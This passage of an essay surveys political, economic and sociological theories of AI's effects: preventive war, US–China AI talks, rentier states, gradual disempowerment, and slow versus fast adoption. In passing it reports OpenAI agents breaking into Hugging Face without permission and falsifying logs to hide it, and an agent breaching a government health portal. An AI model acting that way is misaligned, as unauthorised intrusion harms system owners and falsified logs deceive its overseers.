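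### Invention or adoption

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that being first matters as much as these strategies assume. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, changes the balance of power only when a country uses it across its whole economy. Such widespread adoption takes decades and depends more on large numbers of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant inventors.

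Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding argues that this happened because American firms adopted machine tools in one industry after another, and American colleges trained the mechanical engineers to work with them. In the 1980s Japan was ahead in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake them. Instead, computers spread more widely through the American economy, which had far more software engineers.

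If Ding is right about AI, preventive war makes much less sense. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls only from 0.5 to 0.46 by the second year, and by the same amount each year after that. The state then does better each year by waiting than by attacking, whoever sets the terms.

Hendrycks and colleagues agree that adoption will help determine national strength. They disagree with Ding's argument mainly because they think AI might suddenly produce a decisive weapon, for example by finding every submarine that carries nuclear missiles. Ding's cases can't rule this out, because they concern economic growth over decades. The atomic bomb didn't have to spread through the economy to matter, and the project to build it cost only 0.4 per cent of American output. But the United States was the only country with the bomb for four years and didn't gain lasting control over the Soviet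 Union, so even a revolutionary weapon may not be decisive.

Ding's argument is also weaker when applied to AI because the technologies he studied needed people to install them. An AGI might do much of that work itself. A shortage of engineers would then matter less, although a country would still need chips and power stations.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

In September the American and Chinese governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. Their statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, are nearly identical, except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI". The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI of all kinds, so the term doesn't mean the talks are specifically about machines far more capable than people.

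The channel addresses the first of Fearon's causes of war, private information. In July OpenAI's agents falsified logs to hide their attack on Hugging Face, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A government that found such an agent in a military network might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. A quick warning could prevent this if that government believed it.

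Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to require companies to report serious incidents domestically, then agree on which ones to share with each other. Two months after the announcement, these details were still missing, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

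Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep people involved in any major military action that uses AI. This goes further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a government can't easily check whether a foreign officer is making a decision or just approving whatever a machine recommends, and Bessent didn't mention a way to do so.

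Neither agreement limits how quickly either country develops AI, so neither solves the commitment problem. Three days before the meeting, the United States restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own chips.

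Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says that China trails the United States in AI but is close enough to think it can catch up. He thinks this makes cooperation harder, which is plausible because a country that hopes to win has less reason to accept limits. But in Fearon's model, the same belief removes China's motive for a preventive attack, because a state that expects to catch up doesn't expect its chance of winning to fall if it waits.

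American chip controls could therefore backfire by convincing China that it will never catch up. China would then have more reason to act early, by sabotage or by cutting off the Taiwanese chips that American laboratories depend on. Nothing in the public record suggests that China is close to this point, but the model implies that staying far ahead is safer when the country behind can also expect to share in the benefits.

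### Why rulers need their people

Fearon treats each state as a single person. Within a state, the question is why those in charge would share anything with everyone else. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers had to bargain with the people who could supply the money and soldiers they needed for their wars. Parliaments gained power partly because kings could not easily collect taxes without their consent.

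Suppose a ruler raises 100 a year by taxing people's work. Citizens demand fair elections, which would cost the ruler 10 a year in lost privileges. They threaten a strike that would cut revenue from those taxes by 30 per cent. Refusing would cost 30, so the ruler gives in. If 95 of the 100 came from an oil company instead, the same strike would cost only 1.5, and the ruler could refuse.

Political scientists call a country that lives on such income a rentier state. In 2001 Michael Ross found that countries with a lot of oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They followed individual countries over long periods and found little sign that these countries became less democratic as their oil income grew. Countries such as Saudi Arabia may have had little prospect of democracy even without oil.

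*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, compares a future government that depends on taxes from AI companies to these oil states. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their governments have given citizens jobs, subsidies and free health care, but very little say in how they are governed. If AI has the same effect as oil, people might be comfortable and still have no way to object when the government changes its policies.

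The paper recommends that governments pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. But revenue from a tax on AI doesn't depend on people's work either, so the tax could deepen the problem it is meant to solve. Whether it does depends largely on who controls the money. Since 1982 Alaska has paid every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The governor cut the dividend by about half in 2016, but it has survived, largely because Alaskans vote.

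### Losing power without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the fullest use of this theory, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies even if no machine tried to take it and each step looked sensible. Most stories about AI takeover instead involve a machine that seizes power.

The argument begins with the economy, where firms replace workers because AI is cheaper. Workers then lose their wages and their ability to strike. The government comes to rely on taxes from AI companies and uses AI in its offices, police and army. This removes a check on government that has often mattered, because human officials can leak documents and human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, as Soviet troops did in Moscow in 1991. AI also produces a growing share of the news and entertainment that shape what people want. People might normally use their votes to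 correct the economy or their spending to influence culture, but here they lose both kinds of influence at once.

Some evidence counts against the idea that rulers serve only people they need. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who seldom fight or strike and pay little tax on work. Young men in the United States kept the vote after conscription ended in 1973. Norway was already a democracy when it became a major oil producer, and it has remained one. These cases show that elections and courts can last after the bargains that produced them have ended.

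These examples are reassuring about the near future, but less so about the world Kulveit and colleagues describe. Workers expect to become pensioners themselves, and Norway's government still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and pay most of its taxes. There has not yet been a state that needed almost none of its people, so there is no precedent for whether one would keep listening to them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI improves without interruption while people lose power. Advanced AI needs chip factories, reliable electricity and courts that enforce contracts. If these decayed, AI progress might stop well before people had lost all influence. But an efficient dictatorship could keep the electricity supply running without sharing political control.

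One way to test the theory is to watch the share of government revenue that comes from people's work. Individual income and payroll taxes supplied about 84 per cent of American federal revenue in 2024, although part of the income tax falls on investment income. As long as most revenue comes from work, a government takes a considerable risk by ignoring its workers. If the share fell to 20 per cent and the government still responded to ordinary voters as much as before, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

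### Laws and voters

The American government's response to AI in 2026 was mild at first. On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a committee of the board. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the agreement creates no common auditor and sets no standard method of testing. The companies will develop the standards themselves.

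Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its stated purpose is to keep America leading the world in the technology, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on risks and opportunities.

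Rivalry with China helps explain this caution. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The European Union has no leading laboratory to protect on the same scale, but it also loosened its rules. In July it postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, after firms complained that the law would make them less competitive.

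Lobbying offers another explanation. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often get the regulation they want, because each firm has much at stake and each voter very little. The accord fits this well. So does a Utah bill that would have made the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent, but the White House called it "unfixable" and it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

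But the bill's author, the Republican Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting senator in a primary by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he plans to bring the bill back. Connecticut passed a broad AI law over the industry's objections. Colorado instead replaced its 2024 law with a weaker one while Musk's xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

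In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The question didn't establish which way AI had moved them, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections anyway.

Congress was already considering the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that originally barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting for the largest developers. On 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a new version that would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This was a defeat for the industry, which had wanted a single national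 rulebook, though the bill is still a long way from becoming law.

These events don't contradict *Gradual Disempowerment*, because the American government still depends on its workers. They show that voters can push back while they have influence, and Kulveit and colleagues would say they should do so before they lose it. Stigler's theory gets mixed support, since the industry did better in the White House than in Congress or the Connecticut legislature.

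The two political theories also connect in practice, because the warning channel with China needs companies to tell their own government about serious incidents. A domestic reporting law, like the one now before Congress, would make it easier for the two rivals to trust each other's warnings. It could also help protect the country from an unintended war, though Trump treats guardrails as a threat to American leadership.

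### What political scientists have left unstudied

MAIM depends on how large a lead in AI a government would tolerate from a rival, which nobody knows. Researchers could run exercises with retired American and Chinese officials, varying the size of the rival's lead, how long it is expected to last and how certain the intelligence is. If the officials hardly reacted to the size of the lead but reacted strongly to signs that the rival was losing control of its AI, deterrence would work quite differently from the way it does in Fearon's model.

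Historical data could help too. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps have compiled the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another country's nuclear programme. Researchers could do the same for other technologies, covering successful sabotage, failed attempts, and cases in which a government knew about a threatening project and left it alone.

Political scientists could test the comparison with oil without waiting for AGI, because some local governments already depend partly on AI for revenue. Data centres supply about a third of local revenue in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more of them than almost anywhere else in the world. If the theory holds at this scale, officials there should respond less to residents as that share grows. In 2025, however, the county's supervisors made new data centres harder to build after residents complained.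 One county proves little, and its supervisors have to win elections wherever its revenue comes from. A comparison of many counties over time could show whether officials respond less to complaints about noise and power lines where data centres supply more of the revenue.

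## Society: how fast institutions take up a technology

Ding's argument about national power depends on how long a technology takes to spread. For it to spread, a company has to turn the invention into a product, organisations have to buy it and rearrange their work around it, and governments and professions have to change their rules. Many accounts of a singularity hardly consider how long this takes, and describe the world as changed as soon as the machine is built.

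In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan lists what slows down each stage. The table splits his last stage, adaptation, into two. It also adds a theory that deals with each step and the example of an AI that reads X-rays.

| Step | Example | What slows it down | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | A laboratory trains a model that can spot tumours | Researchers crowd around popular methods | Economics of research |
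| Product | A company builds software that hospitals can use | A model that does well on tests may be unreliable in use | Social construction of technology |
| Adoption | Radiologists start to use it | People need time to learn, and mistakes are dangerous | Diffusion of innovations |
| Reorganised work | The hospital changes who reads which X-rays | Old routines and equipment still work | Organisational inertia |
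| New rules and norms | Regulators decide whether a doctor must sign each report | Laws change slowly and professions defend their work | Theories of professions |

### Why useful inventions spread slowly

In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers described how new ideas spread as people hear about them from others who have tried them. An innovation spreads faster if it is clearly better than what it replaces, is simple, fits what people already believe, and lets them try it on a small scale and see the results. In one of his cases, a health worker spent two years trying to persuade the 200 families of a Peruvian village to boil their drinking water, but only 11 did. Villagers thought of boiled water as something for the sick, and the health worker had spent much of her time with people the others didn't respect. Rogers called people like her change agents, a narrower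 group than Zheng and Akhmad's change agencies.

If people mostly copy each other, adoption follows an S-curve. In the simplest version, the ratio of adopters to holdouts grows by the same percentage every year.

Rogers's theory works best when the invention stays the same while it spreads. In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued that inventions often change as they spread, and that different groups of users help shape the design. Their main example is the bicycle. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycles of the 1870s because they were fast and daring, whereas women and older men thought them dangerous. Manufacturers tried many designs before most people settled on a low bicycle with air-filled tyres, which racing cyclists had laughed at until riders who used them started to win.

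A language model could likewise end up as an assistant, a hidden part of office software or a substitute employee, depending on which customers its makers listen to. The theory explains such outcomes better than it predicts them, because researchers usually decide which groups mattered after they know which design succeeded.

Professions have more power than most users of a technology because the law often reserves work for them. In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott described how they compete for control over particular kinds of work. His theory suggests that doctors will welcome AI for chores they want to hand over and be more cautious about AI that does the work that defines their profession. The results of an American Medical Association survey fit this theory. Most doctors said they used AI, for tasks that included transcribing their notes, but only about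 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023.

Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that established organisations survive because they do the same things reliably, which also makes them bad at changing. On this theory, industries change largely when new organisations replace old ones. How fast AI transforms an industry would then depend more on how easily new firms can enter than on how quickly existing firms learn to use it.

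### Electric motors in factories

The best-known case of slow adoption is the electric motor. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories. The economic historian Paul David, who reports these figures in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), wrote that an observer in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". He was adapting a remark the economist Robert Solow made about computers in 1987.

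Electricity supplied just over 50 per cent of factory power in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929, according to David and Wright (2003) in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*. For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output relative to the labour and capital used had grown by less than 1 per cent a year. In the 1920s it grew by more than 5 per cent a year, and productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of industries.

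Much of the delay came from the buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. At first, owners used electric motors to turn sections of the old shafts. This saved some fuel but left the factory much as it was. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy shafts or walls strong enough to hold them up, so they could be light, single-storey buildings with machines arranged in the order in which materials passed through them. Workers could also repair or rearrange one department without stopping the others.

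It was seldom profitable to rebuild a factory that still worked. Electricity was also expensive until about 1914 to 1917, when large regional power companies brought its price down. They could do this partly because they had escaped regulation by individual towns.

David and Wright attribute only part of the productivity surge to motors. War and new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to other prices, than a decade before. Higher wages gave employers more reason to use each worker well, just when they had money to invest in new plants. Forecasters therefore can't assume that the next technology will have the same forty-year delay.

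Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* applies David's history to chatbots. The comparison works well for organisations, which often add AI to a process designed for people, much as factory owners added motors to their shafts. It works less well for equipment, because an office can use a chatbot without waiting for its building to wear out, although its old databases may cause similar delays.

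### The productivity J-curve

In 2021 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained why productivity statistics can get worse while a useful technology spreads. Firms have to invest in training, new procedures and reorganisation, and statisticians count the cost of this work but not most of what it produces.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each make one unit a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to 90 units and measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, although those ten people have made something valuable. When they return to their old jobs, the new procedures let everyone make 1.2 units a year. Measured productivity is a third higher than at its lowest point, but only a fifth higher than at the start. On a graph it dips and then climbs, like a J. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American productivity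 in 2017 would have been about 16 per cent higher than the official figure if the statistics had included hidden investments connected with computers and software.

Optimists can use the theory to explain disappointing early figures, but a useless technology would produce the same figures at first. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues partly address this problem by inferring the hidden investments from share prices, though investors can also misjudge a new technology.

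Individual firms provide a better test. In 2025 Kristina McElheran and colleagues, including Brynjolfsson, found that American manufacturers that adopted AI tended to lose productivity at first and recover later, and that older firms lost the most. These results support both the J-curve and Hannan and Freeman's theory of inertia. But the data end in 2021, before ChatGPT, and cover industrial uses of AI that needed far more preparation than a chatbot does.

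### AI as Normal Technology

The most influential argument that AI will spread slowly is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Kapoor and Narayanan, the essay behind the World Bank slides. Sayash Kapoor was a doctoral student at Princeton. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since they compare AI with electricity. They mean that AI will change society in the way that earlier general-purpose technologies did, through people's decisions about how to use it. Their argument has roughly these steps:

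1. AI brings most of its benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when laboratories develop it.
2. Between development and widespread use there are several stages, and each has its own speed limit.
3. Most of these limits are outside the machine, in laws, habits and the need to experiment on people, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design.
4. For important work in the real world, AI has to learn by doing, and society will let it practise only as fast as is safe.
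5. AI will therefore take decades to transform the economy, even if its abilities improve quickly.

The conclusion doesn't depend on technical progress slowing down. Interest in the essay surged when GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, but a post in its companion newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, argued that one weak product should not make anyone more sympathetic to the essay's view.

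Kapoor and Narayanan's main example of learning by doing is self-driving cars. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers couldn't let unsafe cars practise freely on public roads. Kapoor and Narayanan also examined about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as by predicting who will commit another crime, and found that most rely on decades-old statistical methods. A good reason for caution is that a widely used program for detecting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals.

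The main reply comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, not the most careful. A hospital may take years to approve a program, but a doctor can open ChatGPT today without asking anyone. A language model also needs less preparation than earlier software because people can instruct it much as they would a junior colleague, and it can do part of the adapting itself.

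In *AI 2027*, AI needs only three important adopters at first: the laboratories, the government and the armed forces. The laboratories know the technology better than anyone and face little regulation. Once they have superintelligence, it could help them overcome other obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to reduce bureaucracy. The argument for fast adoption is strongest for the laboratories. By Anthropic's own count, AI took over about a quarter of the company's research and development within months, although human code review remains a bottleneck. No theory based on how hospitals adopt technology would have predicted this.

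AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive by doing it for a few months. It argues that if AI needs two decades, it is learning inefficiently, and a better AI might not. This is a good reply about driving, but some limits don't depend on how well the learner learns. A trial that measures whether a drug helps patients survive for five years takes at least five years. A superintelligence might design a better trial or predict its result, but the prediction would save time only if regulators accepted it.

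*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, argues that gradual effects would not show that AI is a normal technology, because effects that arrive gradually at first may still end in something unlike any earlier technology. Kapoor and Narayanan partly allow for this, since they make no claims about what comes after the world of advanced AI they describe.

### Machines that nobody adopted

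The first step of the argument has a gap, because a machine can affect people who never chose to use it. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepts that AI's economic effects have been slow so far, but he thinks its dangers are abnormal because its abilities surprise even its developers. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in reply that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt AI. They say their argument about misuse was always a separate one, about whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

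Two months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which had neither adopted them nor given them permission. The break-in is consistent with the claim that AI will transform the economy slowly. But diffusion theory explains little about harm to those who haven't adopted a technology, so someone can accept everything in Rogers's book and still expect a hostile superintelligence.

Kapoor and Narayanan want society to become more resilient, with defences in many places, instead of relying on governments to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. Their own theory suggests this would be hard, because thousands of hospitals, banks and water companies would face the same delays in adopting better defences as with any other technology, and an attacker needs to find only one that has not yet adopted them.

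They also doubt that machines will surpass people at many tasks by as wide a margin as they have at chess. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had beaten debating champions and had been nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Giving to charity isn't necessarily against one's interests, so the prediction may still be correct as worded, but it now looks much less safe.

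### Where the two camps agree

In November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, by Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, brought together the two camps named in its title. Both agreed that AI is a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", which can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. They also agreed that if somebody built and deployed strong AGI within ten years, the results would not be normal at all.

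Whether a laboratory could build such a machine on its own is still disputed. *AI 2027* argues that it could, and its median dates for this were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Kapoor and Narayanan think the machine would have to learn from real-world use, which would limit its speed.

Some of their shared predictions already look too cautious. They expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, though it warned that some of the results could contain errors. This supports *AI 2027* on the speed of technical progress but is weak evidence on the main disagreement. A computer can check a mathematical proof without real-world experiments, so mathematics is among the subjects where AI least needs experience of the world. A better test would be work in which errors do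 serious harm and feedback is slow, such as running a factory or treating chronic illness.

### What the adoption figures measure

Kapoor and Narayanan call an often-cited chart of technology adoption misleading. It shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Facebook or Netflix, but Facebook was of little use until a user's friends had joined, and Netflix charged a subscription. They add that ChatGPT had only about 200 million users a year later, which suggested to them that it had run out of curious early users. Growth then picked up again, and in October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 800 million people used it every week.

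The number of users is also a poor measure of how they use a technology. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. GPT-5 then began to choose the model automatically, and use of reasoning models rose dramatically. Both sides can cite this example. As Kapoor and Narayanan would expect, a better model made little difference until someone built a better product around it. But once the company changed a default setting, the barrier disappeared almost overnight.

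Narayanan writes that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of their working hours. A later estimate, for mid-2025, is still only 5.7 per cent. AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, because an official could decide a country's tariffs in one short session with a chatbot.

Surveys of AI use in the professions give widely different results. AI Futures Project cites one in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. The American Medical Association's figure of 12 per cent dates from about the same time as the 76 per cent figure, so the gap probably reflects who answered and what counted as a clinical decision.

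The US Census Bureau has the most useful data series on businesses because it regularly surveys a large sample. The share of firms using AI rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. The ratio of firms using AI to firms not using it therefore grew at an annual rate of about 46 per cent. If that rate continued, half of American firms would use AI by the end of 2029 and nine in ten by late 2035.

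David and Wright's figures, together with the 5 per cent for 1899, imply that the odds for electric power in factories grew by about 16 per cent a year until 1919 and 15 per cent a year in the 1920s. By this rough comparison, AI is spreading through firms nearly three times as fast as electric motors did. That is much too slow to fit *AI 2027*, but rather fast for a process that takes "decades".

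The comparison has several weaknesses. Rounding alone could move the estimated date when half of firms are users by about a year either way. Nobody knows whether the final share will be close to 100 per cent. Most seriously, the Census figure includes any firm where even one employee drafts letters with a chatbot, whereas the motor figures measure how much of the power was electric. The Census figure is more comparable to the share of factories with at least one motor.

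McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, covers a later stage of adoption. Of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent were expanding their use of AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. But only 37 per cent of respondents reported any effect on profits, roughly the same share as a year earlier. This is what the J-curve predicts for the early years, and it fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view that companies take longer to reorganise around a technology than to buy it. The result would also make sense if the agents don't work very well. The survey relies on what managers report, and McKinsey sells advice on AI, but the flat profit figure is unlikely to help it sell that advice.

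On the whole, the figures for ordinary firms support Kapoor and Narayanan's view, while those for the laboratories support *AI 2027*. Both could therefore be right for several years, until it becomes clear whether the laboratories' AI systems will change other industries quickly.

### Status, identity, trust and resistance

Adoption rates don't measure what a technology does to the people who use it. In 1986 the sociologist Stephen Barley published a study of two Massachusetts hospitals that had installed the same kind of CT scanner. In both hospitals, the technicians who ran the scanners gained independence from the radiologists, but much more in one than in the other. A survey of adoption would have recorded no difference between the two. Researchers could use his method in law firms, where junior lawyers may understand AI better than the partners who supervise them.

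Trust also varies within one organisation. Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina studied three departments of a large American hospital that used AI to help diagnose patients. The AI often disagreed with the doctors without giving reasons, which left them less certain than before. Doctors in only one department consistently used its results, and they had developed ways of questioning them. The other two departments had also adopted the AI, but their doctors looked at its results without consistently using them.

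Experts can also reject a technology because it threatens their idea of themselves. Andrew Nelson and Jennifer Irwin found in 2014 that librarians, who knew more about searching for information than almost anyone, had at first dismissed internet search as inferior. They came to accept it after redefining their role as helping people connect with and interpret information. If this is typical, the people best able to judge an AI's work may be slow to take it seriously, and forecasters who rely on their opinions will underestimate it.

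People who lose their jobs can lose more than their wages. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only factory had closed. The unemployed had far more free time, but they borrowed about half as many library books as before, and many men could hardly say how they had spent the day. The villagers were also desperately poor, so the study can't show what would happen if machines did the work and everyone had a good income. Lottery winners and early retirees could provide better evidence, although they chose to stop working and most of their neighbours still have jobs.

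Organised resistance can delay a technology for much longer than individual reluctance. In 1830 English farm labourers rioted and smashed the threshing machines that had taken away their winter work. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found in 2020 that riots were much more likely in parishes where farmers had the machines. The textile workers of 1812 had failed to stop mechanisation, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the threshing machines did not return on the old scale. The labourers had no vote and no union, but they could burn a farmer's hayricks at night, and the machines saved him too little money to be worth the risk.

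Unions can limit a technology by more peaceful means, such as strikes and contracts. Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract under which studios can't require them to use AI. American dockworkers won limits on full automation of ports in a contract that runs until 2030. Sociologists could compare these workplaces with similar ones that have no such agreement to find out whether the rules changed how people work or only who gets the credit. In either case, a studio would count as an AI user under the Census question.

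## Psychology: how people form beliefs about a singularity and act on them

Workers who strike, investors and regulators act on what they expect a technology to do, and most rely on other people's forecasts. Researchers have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, which leaves a long record of forecasts to check.

### The record of past predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used 257 predictions that two researchers at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) had gathered from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each to a single middle date. The dates differed by decades, and the most common prediction was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away.

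*AI timeline predictions*, a post about the same data, cynically suggests that forecasters choose a gap like this because it gets them attention now and people will have forgotten the prediction by the time it fails. But the habit is poor evidence about AI. If human-level AI arrives in 2035, everyone who said "twenty years" in 2015 will have been right, despite having the same bad reason as earlier forecasters who were wrong.

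Armstrong and Sotala had expected predictions of AGI's arrival to have a poor record. Experts develop good judgement when they make similar predictions often and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Nobody has had that kind of feedback on predictions about AGI.

One of their main findings was a mistake. They reported that the predictions of 62 experts looked just like those of 33 non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had misread a column in the spreadsheet, which recorded how people justified a prediction and not who they were. Kurzweil, Moravec and I. J. Good were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them:

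| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The numbers are small, but AGI researchers seem more optimistic than their colleagues. They may know more, or people who think AGI is near may be more likely to work on it.

Armstrong and Sotala also found no sign that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, a pattern that the writer Kevin Kelly called the "Maes–Garreau law". If everyone did this, a 30-year-old would expect AI in about 50 years and a 70-year-old in about ten, so age and predicted delay would have a strong negative correlation. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* gives the correlation as −0.017, which is practically zero. A few hopeful people could still follow the law without changing the overall result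 much, since the database includes many people who had no such hopes.

Forecasters can overrate their own accuracy. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known cases, including Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Volunteers judged about half of his predictions for 2009 to be true or nearly true, while Kurzweil put the figure at 86 per cent. Half is respectable for predictions made ten years ahead, but it gives much less support to his predictions for later dates than 86 per cent would.

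The wording of a question can shift people's forecasts by decades. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. When asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the researchers gave a combined forecast of an even chance by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave an even chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart.

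### Underestimating growth

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index for five successive years: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. They asked what the index would be five years later. Each figure is roughly 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. Two-thirds of the participants gave less than a tenth of that.

This bias affects what people do. In March 2020 Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that Americans made the same mistake about the spread of the coronavirus, and that people who were helped to correct it were more supportive of social distancing.

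Kurzweil often replies to critics that they imagine progress in a straight line. The experiments support him in that people do underestimate steady compound growth, but can't show that computing will keep growing that way, which Modis disputes. People who know about the bias can make the opposite mistake and extend a curve that is about to flatten, as von Foerster did with population.

### Panels that fell behind

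Experienced forecasters have also underestimated AI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. For four months, 169 people made and discussed forecasts about threats to humanity. About half were experts and the rest were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events.

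In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that, among its participants, superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across four AI tests, including the olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of about 10 per cent, and experts about 25 per cent.

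One such surprise proves little, because an event with a 2.3 per cent chance should happen about once in 43 tries. But the forecasters were too cautious on all four tests. They also expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper by 2024 than it did, so they don't seem to underestimate technology in general. This is evidence against growth bias as the whole explanation.

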